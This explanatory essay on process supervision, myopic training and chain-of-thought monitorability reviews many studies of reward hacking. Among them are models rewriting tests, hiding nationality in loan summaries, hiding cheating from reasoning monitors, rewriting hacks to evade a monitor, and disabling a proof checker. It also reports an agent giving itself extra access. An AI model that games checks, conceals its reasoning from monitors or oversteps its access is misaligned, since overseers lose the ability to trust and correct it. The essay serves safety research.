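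Their claim about flattery is true of outcomes themselves, but training uses measurements of outcomes. In the Countdown experiment, the measurement was a test that the model could rewrite, and the gap they call narrow was wide enough that the model stopped solving the puzzle. In Camera Dropbox, the agent blocked the sensor. Their case is much stronger where the system cannot interfere with the measurement. Rahman and colleagues' model trained on answer checks without the collapse that the unrestricted graders caused. Uesato and colleagues similarly suggest using outcome feedback where a reliable and complete measure exists and process feedback elsewhere.

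The experiments fit Farquhar and colleagues' expectation that failures under an approval-based reward are easier to catch. A reader will notice an unrelated problem at the end of a solution, and a few lines of code can find a command that an agent has run three times in a row. By contrast, in the multi-step hack from the loan experiment, the model hid an applicant's nationality in the tone of its summaries, and the monitor almost never objected. An approval-based reward can have this advantage even when it is easier to game than a well-protected outcome measure.

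The comparison has limits. The obvious hacks came from fairly small models that had no need to be subtle, and the researchers could see the failure in test results. The mistake about Bob's two balls is much harder to spot, and a model trained for long against a careful overseer would be rewarded for similarly subtle errors. A padded solution to a mathematics problem also hurts nobody, so these experiments cannot show whether single-step hacks would do less damage in the world.

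## Rewarding a model's written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. Developers can treat this text, called the *chain of thought* (CoT), as a series of steps and reward the ones an overseer approves of, as in the mathematics experiments. The text can also help detect cheating, because a model that intends to rig a test may write down its plan, which a monitor, usually another language model, can then flag. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), monitoring chains of thought can work far better than monitoring only actions and outputs.

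Rewarding a model's written reasoning conflicts with using that reasoning to detect bad behavior. A model can earn a reward for acceptable reasoning by changing what it does, or by changing only what it writes. If it changes only what it writes, the bad behavior continues but no longer shows in the reasoning.

A chain of thought is *monitorable* to the extent that a reader can use it to detect misbehavior. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) called this a "new and fragile opportunity" for AI safety. The paper's many authors included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Two of them, David Lindner and Rohin Shah, had also worked on MONA, so researchers can support process supervision and also care about keeping reasoning readable.

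### Reasons to grade the reasoning

Grading a model's reasoning can improve it. In mathematics, feedback on individual steps helped reduce wrong steps in solutions that reached the right answer, and developers may want the same for safety. DuoAlign, a method described in *One Model, Two Modes* (2026), trains models that handle both images and text, and rewards their reasoning and answers separately. If a safe answer earns 0.6 but the reasoning contains unsafe material, the reasoning's reward falls by one point to −0.4. The model regains that point whether it stops considering the unsafe material or only stops writing about it.

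A more speculative argument is that rewarding the written reasoning could improve a model's character. If training shapes only the model's answers, the model may learn to predict what good behavior looks like while its reasoning follows other motives. Holding the reasoning and the answers to the same standard might lead the same motives to guide both. This argument assumes that training on the text changes the motives behind it, which experiments with monitors cast doubt on.

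### Training against a monitor

Baker and colleagues at OpenAI published the best-known of these experiments in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* in March 2025. They studied a model that exploited flaws in the tests that checked its code. A second language model monitored its chain of thought for signs of cheating, and the researchers then added the monitor's judgment to the training reward. The model learned to keep its intentions out of its reasoning but kept cheating. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Yan and Hewitt, 2026) lists four other studies in which training against a monitor made reasoning less useful for monitoring.

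As in the Countdown experiment, the model switched to something the monitor could not detect. Because the penalty here applies to the text while the reward comes from the behavior, the nearest unblocked strategy is to cheat without mentioning it.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, describes a test of how much repeated attempts help a model evade a monitor. Anthropic took transcripts of reward hacks that its monitor reliably caught and asked the model to rewrite them to be harder to detect. After one rewrite, the monitor still rated every hack a severe issue. When the model had up to 50 attempts and could see the monitor's reasoning between rounds, it got about 40% of the hacks rated below severe. Training against a monitor also gives a model many attempts with feedback, although the feedback is a score rather than an explanation.

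### The run that rewarded mentioning nationality

A model can leave its reasons out of the text even when nobody penalizes it for stating them. In the MONA team's loan task, where ordinary RL taught a model to signal nationality through tone, the monitor was supposed to penalize any mention of nationality. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the penalty, so the model could have gained up to 1 point for mentioning nationality. The results were almost the same as in the normal runs. The model still didn't mention nationality and signaled it in other ways.

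This strategy gave up a lot of reward. A summary that stated the nationality could have earned up to 1 point from the monitor and another for the decision, whereas a hidden signal could earn only the point for the decision. The model missed the extra reward because it almost never mentioned nationality, and reinforcement learning can reinforce only what a model tries. Farquhar and colleagues suspect that ordinary safety training before the experiment had taught it not to display bias in loan decisions, which would have made varying the tone easier to learn than breaking that habit.

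This explanation is a guess, since the team did not report a comparison with a model that had skipped safety training. If it is right, hidden reasoning can arise from two stages of training that each look harmless. Developers might first train a model not to reason openly about deceiving people, and later train it in an environment that happens to reward deception. The model could then become deceptive without writing about deception, even if nobody graded its reasoning in the second stage. In *Do models say what they learn?*, the model's reasoning also concealed the role of nationality, although there was no monitor.

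### Misleading reasoning without any grading

Yan and Hewitt tested whether a faulty reward on outputs is enough to make reasoning misleading. They trained three language models on three tasks, and no grader looked at the reasoning. For each task, one copy of the model received a correct reward and another received a faulty one:

- In a writing task with a word limit, the faulty reward went to answers that exceeded the limit.
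- In a judging task, the model scored two replies that people had rated equally, one from Google's Gemini and one from Anthropic's Claude. The faulty reward favored Gemini.
- In a programming task, the faulty reward went to programs that passed some of the tests but not all.

Both copies saw the same prompts, so nothing in a prompt revealed the hack. By the end of training, the models with faulty rewards hacked between 59% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and task. A monitor that knew the intended task and read the reasoning flagged only 18% of the hacked attempts on average. In the writing task, some answers were three times the length limit, although the reasoning was mostly about staying within it.

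One of Yan and Hewitt's measures is the share of attempts by models with faulty rewards that the monitor flags, multiplied by the share of the other models' attempts that it correctly leaves unflagged. The average score was 0.17, below the 0.25 (0.5 × 0.5) that a monitor would score by flipping a coin.

Training still affects a model's written reasoning when only the output is graded. Each update changes the probability of every word in an attempt, including the reasoning, based on the reward for the output. Habits that a model learns for its outputs can also spread to its reasoning.

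These hacks needed very little thought, however, and a model can produce a long answer or favor Gemini without planning in writing. Anthropic has little confidence that any leading model gives a complete account of its reasoning. But it says Mythos Preview appears to write down its thoughts when it needs a long chain of them, each dependent on the last, because it can do only so much in a single pass through the network. To check for hidden codes, the company replaced the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase, and the model performed no worse. Complicated misbehavior may therefore remain visible longer than simple misbehavior. But nobody knows how far a model's need to write things down can overcome a learned tendency to leave them out.

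Yan and Hewitt tried to restore the link between reasoning and behavior. They had a language model study attempts with high and low rewards and guess what the reward favored, and they put this guess in the prompt during training. The models began to state the faulty objective openly, for instance that they needed to write a buggy program. Monitorability rose by 24 or 42 percentage points, depending on the measure.

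Another approach rewards reasoning for how much it reveals instead of how good it looks. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) proposes maximizing I(O; Z | X), the amount that the reasoning Z tells a reader about the output O when the reader already knows the prompt X. Let Y be the property that a monitor cares about, such as whether a program rigs its tests. The quantity then splits into two parts:

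I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | X, Y).

The monitor needs information about the rigging, but training rewards all information about the output, so the reasoning could become more informative about the program's layout without revealing any more about the rigging. It could also degenerate into a copy of the output. Even so, Anwar and Bakker (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, used this kind of objective to recover most or all of the lost monitorability in three models whose reasoning had become less informative. A blanket rule against rewarding chains of thought would exclude this method, even though its reward doesn't encourage a model to hide anything.

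### Which proposal removes the incentive to hide

People who want training to be safe disagree about whether to reward reasoning. Shah recalled in an online discussion that many people at OpenAI wanted to avoid process-based training for safety reasons, because they did not want to put pressure on the chain of thought. He estimated that five to ten people at Google DeepMind favored it, also for safety reasons. Shah still favors it, mainly for long tasks whose results are hard to check. He does not object to outcome rewards for short tasks that a program can verify.

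Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks that both kinds of training are worth exploring separately but that mixing them would be bad. Another participant, replying to the view that they are fine in isolation, proposed dividing each step in two. The model first reasons in text that no grader sees. It then proposes a step, which an overseer grades, and the training is myopic.

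Suppose honest work earns 0.6 for its result and cheating earns 1.0. If training grades the reasoning, a monitor subtracts 0.7 whenever the text reveals the cheating, so open cheating earns 0.3 but hidden cheating still earns 1.0. If an overseer grades the proposed action instead, honest work earns 0.6 and cheating earns 0.4.

| What training rewards | Honest work | Cheating openly in the reasoning | Cheating with clean reasoning |
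|---|---|---|---|
| Results only | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Results and reasoning | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Reasoning only | 0 | −0.7 | 0 |
| Approval of the proposed action only | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

When training rewards only results, the model learns to cheat but gains nothing by hiding it. A monitor can still catch the cheating, as long as developers use what it flags to fix the task rather than to penalize the model. Adding a reward for clean reasoning is worst, because the model then both cheats and hides it, a result that supports Kokotajlo's warning.

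Rewarding only the reasoning removes the incentive to cheat but not the incentive to hide cheating. A model that cheats for some other reason, such as a habit from earlier training, still gains 0.7 in reward by not mentioning it.

Only the last arrangement removes both incentives in this example. A misleading proposal could still win approval, but the model would gain nothing by disguising its plan in the private text, so a monitor might find the plan there. This arrangement does not address habits that spread from graded text to ungraded text, and nobody appears to have published a test of it.

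Developers who use myopic optimization still have to decide whether to grade the reasoning. Under MONA's definition, a chain of thought and the action that follows it normally belong to the same step, and the overseer may or may not read the reasoning. Developers could make the reasoning a separate step with its own reward, like the summary in the loan task. Rewarding the summary separately worked because the model made its decision from the summary alone. A typical reasoning model still sees the whole prompt when it answers, so it could earn approval for neutral reasoning and then base its answer on the nationality in the prompt. Myopia would remove the incentive to encode a signal in the reasoning, but the reasoning could still be a poor guide to the answer.

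### What AI companies do

OpenAI and Anthropic both aim to keep chains of thought out of the reward, but both have accidentally failed to do so. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that a technical error had given the code that computes rewards access to the reasoning in about 8% of Mythos Preview's RL episodes. The affected tasks involved operating a computer's graphical interface, office work and some science problems. The error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In one deliberate exception, Anthropic used filters with access to chains of thought to screen some of the transcripts from earlier models that it used as training examples.

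This was not the first such case. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, describes a separate, much smaller error in training Opus 4.6. The reasoning of the older Claude Opus 4 was also exposed to the reward, apparently because Anthropic had not made clear that it wanted to avoid this. Redwood suggests checking for such exposure by changing the reasoning in a sample of attempts, leaving everything else the same, and seeing whether the reward changes.

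In August 2026, Anthropic published new estimates of the share of training episodes affected, which the writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in his commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). The estimated share was 5.1% for Mythos Preview, 2.7% for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, 1.4% for Claude Opus 4.7, and below 0.3% for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8. Mowshowitz describes all these figures as lower bounds, and Anthropic acknowledged that it had repeatedly found new leaks after believing it had removed almost all of them.

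According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic believes that the exposure made Mythos Preview substantially harder to monitor. The evidence comes from SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model tries to complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing. In the April report, Mythos Preview succeeded in about 3.8% of attempts with long chains of thought, compared with about 0% for earlier models. Mythos Preview was also much more capable than those models, so the comparison alone does not show how much of the increase was due to the exposure.

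OpenAI's accident affected several models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, but not GPT-5.5. The company found it with a new automated system that scans training runs for graded reasoning. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines OpenAI's conclusion that the grading probably did little harm. The affected grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's attempts. OpenAI found that seeing the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the grader's scores, and that a general measure of monitorability stayed about the same. In most of its controlled experiments, grading more attempts also didn't change the properties of reasoning it tested.

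Redwood mostly agreed, but pointed out that these measures could miss a rare and important change. Suppose the model mentioned a desire for power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, which made up 1.5% of the total, and the grader penalized only those mentions. The penalty would then apply to 15 in a million attempts. Across a very large training run, that might be enough to teach the model not to mention such goals while barely changing the general measure. Redwood estimated a roughly 3% chance that the grading had suppressed concerning statements of this kind.

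Preventing accidents would not remove every pressure on the reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood guesses that Anthropic's ordinary training has affected its models' reasoning more than the accidents have, because the models do not sharply distinguish the space for thinking from the one for answering. Training on transcripts from older models can also pass on those models' habits. Anthropic traces one such chain back to early models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning.

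Anthropic has also followed the rule against mixing rewards when training a model's actions. After Mythos Preview took destructive shortcuts and gave itself extra access during internal use, the company added training tasks that penalize such behavior. These tasks give no reward for completing the work, because such a reward could teach the model to do the same things more covertly.

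## Whether approved steps can add up to a loophole

An overseer can approve every action in a run and still object to what the actions achieve together. Training might encourage such a combination by rewarding it, but the combination might also arise without encouragement. Myopic optimization removes only the encouragement, and Farquhar and colleagues state that a multi-step hack may still occur even if training optimizes its objective perfectly.

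### Paths that look best at every step

In their blog post on MONA, Farquhar and colleagues concede that the path to a serious multi-step hack may also be the one that seems best to humans at each step. For example, an agent that manages a company's purchasing might have to cut the cost of storing its records. It might move the payment logs to a cheaper server, compress them, delete apparent duplicates, and then shorten how long the server keeps records. An overseer could reasonably prefer each proposal to the alternatives, yet by the end nobody could check what the agent had been buying. No step would have earned a reward for weakening oversight, but the overseer's preference for cheap storage would still have weakened it.

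The MONA paper says an agent can find a hack "by accident" that takes longer than its optimization horizon, if the preparations also score well in the short term. Farquhar and colleagues consider this much less dangerous than training that searches for hacks. They think that long plans whose results look good but are actually bad are hard to find, and that a myopic agent is very unlikely to find and exploit one without explicit planning.

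That is a judgment about how rare such plans are, and according to the paper, accidental hacks are an obstacle to a straightforward proof. The judgment is more convincing for elaborate hacks, such as tampering with several sensors in the right order, than for simple ones. An ordinary preference for easy, quick or tidy work may be enough to lead an agent into a simple hack.

### How approval errors accumulate

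Even a careful overseer makes occasional mistakes, and long tasks offer many chances to make them. Suppose a task has 200 steps, and the overseer has a 0.5% chance of wrongly approving each one. If the errors are independent, the chance of completing the task without a wrong approval is 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 37%. Raising that chance to 95% would require an error rate of about one in 3,900 steps.

Most wrong approvals do little harm. In the comments on the blog post, Shah gave the example of an agent booking a restaurant table, whose inattentive overseer approves a click on the "Menu" link. The agent should then go back, and the overseer, who can see what has happened so far, is unlikely to make the same mistake again, so the agent ends up only somewhat inefficient. Errors are more serious when later steps cannot undo them, as when an agent deletes a backup, or when several errors combine.

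How often wrong approvals combine into a loophole depends on whether the errors are independent. If a loophole requires two particular wrong approvals, each with a probability of 0.5%, and the errors are independent, both occur in one case in 40,000. If both come from the same blind spot, the figure could be as high as one in 200. Shared blind spots make errors cluster, so more runs have no errors, but the runs with errors are more likely to contain the combination a loophole needs.

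In a discussion of researcher Richard Ngo's 2020 essay *Arguments against myopic training*, fellow researcher Alex Turner doubted that many roughly independent judgments would combine into a dangerous policy. Ngo replied that the judgments are not independent, because the overseer makes each one by asking whether an action will lead to the desired result. An overseer with a mistaken idea of that result will make the same kind of error throughout the task.

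Training can also raise the error rate, because it makes steps that the overseer overrates more common. An error rate measured before training may therefore underestimate the trained model's error rate.

### Steps judged without their context

Some steps look harmless only because the overseer does not know their context. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to work out which records in a telecom data set belonged to the same customer. The agent found the task's public code repository, downloaded files containing the hidden answers and converted them into the required format. Its submission passed ten tests and earned full reward.

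An overseer who saw only the conversion would have seen routine data formatting. An overseer who also saw the earlier steps would have seen the download, but would still have needed to know what the files contained. The same lack of context also reduces capability, because an overseer may reject a useful step whose purpose is unclear.

Shah recommends that the overseer see the history of the run and, for agents that operate a computer, the immediate result of each action, such as the page that a click opens. Showing the immediate result slightly relaxes the rule against observing consequences, but it should add little danger because a MONA agent already has an incentive to influence the state right after its action. Letting the overseer see later results would be a bigger change.

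But long histories are hard to read. Another commenter on the blog post proposed that copies of the model debate which of two next steps is better until a human rater is convinced. One copy might point out that a step that sounds insightful only rephrases a sentence from 50,000 tokens earlier. The human would then need to read only the disputed passages, which works if the debaters can find the passages that matter.

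### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported that debaters often cannot find the errors in dishonest arguments. In the experiments, two people defended opposing answers to a physics question before a judge who could not assess the whole argument. The debate narrowed to one disputed claim at a time, until it reached a claim simple enough for the judge to decide. The researchers hoped that an honest debater could always steer the debate toward the error in a dishonest argument.

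But a dishonest debater could construct an argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem. Both debaters know the conclusion is false, but the argument has many steps and only a few are wrong, so the honest debater can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong. A dishonest debater can make the same objection to a long, sound argument. The judge cannot tell the two situations apart, because almost any step the judge examines will be correct in both.

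Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number known to be a product of smaller primes, although nobody has published the factors. A dishonest debater claims that it has no smaller prime factors, arguing that there are none below some number X and none above it. At least one of these claims must be false, but an honest debater who could reliably say which would be able to factor the number. Splitting each range again produces more claims, nearly all of them true. Barnes and Christiano do not think this example would defeat a real debate, because the honest side could explain that factoring is unusually hard. But they constructed less conspicuous arguments of this kind for all the physics questions they were studying.

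The debater can follow this recipe without knowing where the error is. The debater looks for a claim that would support the answer, is probably true if the answer is right, and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater then defends that claim the same way, and so on. An AI that has learned to produce plausible support for its proposals could do something similar without knowing which of its statements are false.

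Spot checks help only with some arguments. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and a single error ruins it. Checking 50 steps at random has a 5% chance of finding the error. If it takes at least 100 errors to ruin the argument, the same 50 checks would find at least one error in a ruined argument more than 99% of the time. Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust an argument if it is short enough for them to find a single flaw, or if it fails only when it has many flaws. They believe that many important decisions have no supporting argument of either kind.

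Shorter arguments may not be possible. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an AI's own reasoning can be short while the version a person can judge is too long for the AI to write out. If the length of the human version were the square of the original's, for example, 10,000 steps would become 100 million.

Barnes and Christiano studied obfuscated arguments in debates, not step rewards, but they expected the problem to affect other methods that break a question into parts for people to judge, including Ought's proposal. Myopic training helps only partly. If the argument extends over many steps, the agent gets no credit for planting a claim that will be useful later. But if it fits within one step, training reinforces an obfuscated argument that convinces the overseer, as it would any other single-step hack. A long argument can also contain an honest mistake, which no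 change to the incentives would remove.

### What formal proof guarantees

Formal proofs do not have this problem. Each line must follow from earlier lines by fixed rules, and a program can check every line. The rules preserve truth, so if the assumptions are true and every step is valid, the conclusion is true, however long the proof is.

Approval is fallible evidence that a step is good, so the more steps there are, the less certain it is that all of them are good. Even if every approval were correct, the steps might still add up to a loophole, because good steps can combine badly, just as two drugs that are safe separately can be dangerous together.

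Even when every step of a formal proof is valid, it may prove the wrong statement. Suppose a developer asks for proof that a program's output is always in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this. The developer left a loophole in the statement by forgetting to require that the output contain the same items as the input.

The program that checks the proof must also actually check it. Zheng and colleagues found an agent that had to prove a theorem in Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs. The agent changed a setting in its source code so that Lean's core skipped its check, then submitted something that did not prove the theorem. A separate, isolated program rebuilt the project from the agent's files, which included that setting, and so gave the agent full reward.

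Formal proof also covers only claims that someone can state in a formal language. It can replace approval for some mathematics and software, but not for judgments such as whether to send an email or which research direction looks promising.

### Choosing the size of a step

Developers can divide the same work into a few large steps or many small ones. A large step gives the model more room to hide a hack, but when the steps are small, more of the result depends on how they combine, which nobody judges.

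The effect on approval errors depends on how quickly a step becomes harder to judge as it grows. Suppose a task consists of 200 commands, and the overseer judges them either one at a time or in groups of ten. If errors are independent, the chance of getting through the task without a wrong approval is as follows:

| How the overseer judges | Steps | Error rate per step | Chance of no wrong approval |
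|---|---|---|---|
| One command at a time | 200 | 0.5% | 37% |
| Groups of ten, ten times as error-prone | 20 | 5% | 36% |
| Groups of ten, twenty times as error-prone | 20 | 10% | 12% |
| Groups of ten, four times as error-prone | 20 | 2% | 67% |

If the error rate grows in proportion to the size of the step, step size makes almost no difference. Smaller steps are better if the error rate grows faster, for instance because the commands interact in complicated ways. Larger steps are better if seeing the commands together makes their purpose clear.

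Step size also determines which hacks training can reinforce. If a single step contains every command a hack needs, the step's score reinforces the hack whenever the overseer fails to notice it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore treat enlarging the step as nearly the same choice as lengthening the optimization horizon. Larger steps give the overseer more context but weaken the protection that myopia provides.

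Opinions vary on how much a computer-using agent should do in one step. If each action were as small as a single click, Shah would group perhaps 100 actions into a step. The commenter who suggested debates would have raters prefer several steps they can understand to one large step they can't, even if the large step is correct. Both suggestions concern agents that are not much more capable than people, and neither Shah nor the commenter offers experimental evidence.

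### A goal of the model's own

In all of these cases, the agent only follows the overseer's scores, but a model might also pursue a goal of its own. Farquhar and colleagues describe a model that, within a single step, reasons about its goals and how it is built, then takes an action that commits its future selves to the course that best serves those goals. The training rewards give it no incentive to do this, but a model selected for other qualities might also be inclined to do it.

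Such a goal could come from goal misgeneralization, in which a model learns a goal that fits the training rewards but differs from the intended one in new situations. In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, Byrnes expects myopic training to allow this. An auditor tries to predict what a proposal would lead to, so a model that predicts the same thing can better predict what the auditor will approve. The model's expectations about the future therefore correlate with its rewards, and it may come to care about the future itself.

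Training would discourage the model from giving up approval now for a better result later. But Byrnes points out that caring about the future usually helps the model win approval, so training reinforces the long-term goal. That goal might conflict with winning approval only in an unfamiliar situation. A capable model could then do something irreversible on its first attempt, before training could correct it.

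Karnofsky thinks that, under process-based supervision, this danger is noticeably less likely than the danger of reinforcing unintended outcomes. Byrnes would mostly share that optimism about a system trained almost entirely to imitate human writing, since it would tend to plan as people do. But he credits the imitation, not process supervision. He was thinking of future systems that learn somewhat like a brain, and he warns that his argument may not apply to language models.

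Ngo's essay makes a more general case that myopic training does not produce short-sighted thinking. Let M(s, a) be the overseer's approval of action a in situation s, and let s′ be the situation that follows. Define a new reward:

R(s, a) = M(s, a) − γ maxₐ′ M(s′, a′),

where maxₐ′ M(s′, a′) is the highest approval available at the next step and γ is the discount factor. Ordinary RL on R has the same optimal policy as myopic training on M. For example, suppose thorough tests get an approval of 0.8 and trivial ones 0.7, and the highest approval at the next and final step is 0.5 after thorough tests and 1.0 after trivial ones. With γ = 1, the converted rewards for the tests are 0.3 and −0.3. Adding the final step gives totals of 0.8 and 0.7, which are the original approvals.

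The equivalence shows that the same behavior can be optimal under both kinds of training. If that behavior requires predicting distant consequences, a model must learn to predict them to succeed under either kind. The equivalence does not make ordinary RL on the approvals themselves safe, because the conversion works by subtracting exactly what a step would gain from later approval.

Shah agreed with this in the discussion, but he and Ngo disagreed about what an overseer would approve. Ngo expected that a competitive agent would need an overseer who scores actions by their likely outcomes. Gaining power helps with almost any outcome, so the overseer would end up rewarding steps that gain power. Shah replied that an overseer would disapprove of an agent that tried to take over the world to collect more berries. He argued that small errors in a reward function can encourage catastrophic behavior,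 while small errors in approval are unlikely to.

Their disagreement depends largely on whether the overseer or the agent is more capable. Shah had in mind an overseer who, with AI help, understands more than the agent. He accepted that an overseer of a more intelligent agent would probably have to judge actions by their consequences. The MONA experiments do not settle the disagreement, because they tested agents on the kinds of task used in training and did not test for goals that appear only on other kinds of task.

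### How hacks are spread over real runs

Two studies from the fall of 2026 examined how hacks are distributed over long runs. Neither trained its agents with MONA, so they show what an overseer of current agents would face, not how well myopic training works.

Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, built HackBench from 169 agent runs of machine learning research, all containing reward hacks. In one, the agent edited the grading program to keep its best result instead of the average. In another, it returned dummy text while a program was measuring its speed. The median run had 264 commands and more than a million characters. The median number of hacking commands per run was one, and the median share was 0.6%.

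Every run had at least one hacking command, so a median of one means at least half had exactly one. If each command counts as a step, those may be single-step hacks, which myopic optimization does not prevent. But the labels may leave out preparation, such as reading the grading program to find a weakness. The researchers also created most of the hacks themselves, using a language model to insert them into 128 honest runs, because agents rarely hacked when their instructions forbade it. They found only 41 runs with natural hacks. The figures therefore show how hard a hack can be to find in a long record, but they are weak evidence of how often agents spread hacks over several steps.

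Zheng and colleagues provide better evidence on that. From more than 31,000 public runs on three benchmarks, they selected 456 for people to examine closely. Reward hacking occurred in 314 of these, but that does not indicate how common it is, because the sample included exploits that researchers had deliberately elicited. Reviewers divided the hacking into 419 episodes and traced the weaknesses the agent used in each.

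In 110 episodes, the agent entered through one weakness and affected the result through another. In all but four of these, the two weaknesses belonged to different classes. Most often, the agent first gained control of something the evaluation relied on. In 24 cases, the evaluation then took its score from a source the agent controlled, and in 21 it counted a failure, such as a crash, as a success. Each weakness might look minor on its own.

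The timing also suggests that hacks can be hard to spot from a run's early steps. Agents typically did legitimate work first. The median first attempt at an exploit came 60% of the way through the run, and the median first success at 76%. Myopic optimization is meant to stop reinforcing chains of steps like these, but an agent that can assemble one might still do so for other reasons, including a goal it acquired earlier.

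### Judging the whole run

If approved steps can add up to a loophole, the overseer could also judge the whole run. This may restore the incentive for multi-step hacks, depending on how developers use the judgment.

Adding a score for the finished run to each step's reward restores the incentive to exploit a loophole. Suppose a grader gives thorough tests 0.8 and trivial tests 0.7. A reviewer then gives the finished run 0.6 if the tests are thorough, because the program fails some of them, and 0.9 if the tests are trivial, because the program passes them all. If the review has weight w, writing thorough tests earns 0.8 + 0.6w and writing trivial ones earns 0.7 + 0.9w. The model learns to write trivial tests whenever w is above one third. A reviewer who recognized the trick could give the run a low score, but safety would then depend on recognizing the hack, which MONA is meant to make unnecessary.

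Ngo made the same point about overseers who wait until the end of a run to approve each action. If the early actions manipulate the overseer into overrating the result, the overseer will approve all of them. Shah had suggested in 2020 that overseers could look at a full run before scoring its steps, but he agreed they should not wait long enough for the manipulation to happen.

A review that only subtracts reward for the hacks it detects, and never adds reward for a good result, is somewhat safer because an undetected hack earns no more from the review than honest work does. But an agent that hacks for another reason still gains by hiding the hack, and its early steps get credit for making the later review less likely to detect it. The incentive to hack also returns if the review penalizes honest runs more often than hacked ones.

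The overseer can instead judge the whole plan in advance, as Karnofsky proposed, which keeps observed outcomes out of the reward. Barnes and Christiano used a similar remedy for arguments whose claims are all true but misleading overall, by separately asking which answer the claims support when taken together. For an agent, the overseer could ask whether the proposed steps would together serve the task's purpose. A misleading plan would then be a single-step hack, and the overseer would have to anticipate how the steps interact. In the purchasing example, the overseer might notice from the full plan that the payment logs would disappear.

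Developers can also review finished runs without using the results as rewards. This creates no incentive within training and can still reveal combinations of steps the overseer missed. However, current models are unreliable reviewers. In HackBench, Li and colleagues had language models read each full transcript and list the commands that made up the hack. The best model, Claude Opus 5, found 73% of them on average, and 70% of the commands it listed were correct. Most of the other models did much worse. The test included only hacked runs, so these figures do not show how often a model would report a hack where there was none.

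Reviewers do better with records of what happened on the computer. Zheng and colleagues tested whether a reviewer could tell if an agent had used a weakness or had only worked on a task that contained one. A language model that saw only the task, the transcript and the result was right 36% of the time. Their own system also had records of which files the evaluation read and where the score came from. It withheld a verdict on 18 of 144 runs and judged 96% of the rest correctly. In the runs it judged, it failed to attribute the exploit to the agent in 2 of 52 exploit runs and wrongly attributed one to the agent in 3 of 74 honest runs.

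## What process supervision costs in capability

The *alignment tax* is the capability, money or time that developers give up to make a system safer. Under process supervision, developers must pay for judgments of individual steps. The trained system may also score lower on the measures developers use to compare models, and it may never learn good strategies that the overseer cannot recognize.

### Paying for judgments

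In the comments on the MONA blog post, Daniel Kokotajlo sketched what the judging might involve for an agent learning to use a computer. The agent takes a trillion basic actions, such as clicks, and writes ten trillion tokens (words or parts of words). For each action, three models spend 10,000 tokens debating whether it is a good idea. The debates would total ten quadrillion tokens, a thousand times as many as the agent wrote.

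Shah replied that an agent this weak would not need debates, because one person or language model could judge its actions. He also suggested grouping 100 basic actions into a step, which would cut any debates to ten times the agent's own output. Overseers could also audit a small sample of steps, as in the procedure Byrnes reconstructed from Karnofsky's proposal, but the agent would then learn from fewer judgments.

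Judges that need little compute can also be good. *Scaling Agentic Capabilities, Not Context* (2026) describes training agents on long tasks with *rubrics*, which are lists of weighted criteria written for each task. Small language models grading with rubrics gave stronger and more stable training signals than much larger models grading without them. However, these judges scored whole attempts, and forecasting the value of a single step may be harder.

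The training procedure itself adds little work. Shah recalled that running MONA was about as hard as running ordinary RL, but added that his team had not faced the difficulty of defining approval for a realistic task.

### Lower measured reward

Farquhar and colleagues expect MONA agents to often look worse than agents trained by ordinary RL with equivalent supervision. This is true almost by definition, because ordinary RL maximizes total reward and MONA does not.

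Lower reward under process supervision does not always mean lower capability, because some of the missing reward could only be earned by hacking. In the loan task, a model that ignored nationality could average a reward of at most 0.4, so any reward ordinary RL earned above that came from the hack. In the programming task, the MONA models earned less reward but wrote better programs. Developers need a trustworthy evaluation, kept out of training, to tell whether a drop in reward reflects less hacking or a real loss of capability.

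Process supervision sacrifices real capability when the overseer's forecast is wrong and the measured outcome is right. Suppose an agent can speed up a website in two ways. The overseer expects rewriting the database queries to be worth 0.7 and storing finished pages to be worth 0.6, but the true values are 0.5 and 0.9. An agent trained with ordinary RL tries both and learns to store the pages, while one trained with MONA keeps rewriting queries as long as the overseer believes the mistaken forecast. An overseer who studied the results could correct the forecast, but later approvals would then reflect information about outcomes, including any loophole in how developers measured them.

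The loss in capability varies widely. In grade-school mathematics, Uesato and colleagues got about the same share of correct answers with process supervision as with outcome supervision. When Heath replaced perfect approval with a learned version in Camera Dropbox, the best agent behaved as intended in only 11.9% of episodes.

### Move 37

In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a match of the board game Go against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game surprised expert commentators because a human professional would almost never have chosen it. AlphaGo won the game. In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, Byrnes uses the move as an example of an effective action taken for reasons that people cannot follow. He also quotes professional players who said their teachers would have slapped their wrists for moves like AlphaGo's.

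AlphaGo could learn to play this way because part of its training rewarded it for winning games against versions of itself. A move that led to wins became more likely, even if nobody could say why it worked. If professionals had scored each move before seeing the rest of the game, they would probably have scored a conventional move above move 37, and myopic training would have made move 37 rarer. Christiano's approval-directed agent, which plays only the chess moves its overseer thinks are good, has the same limitation.

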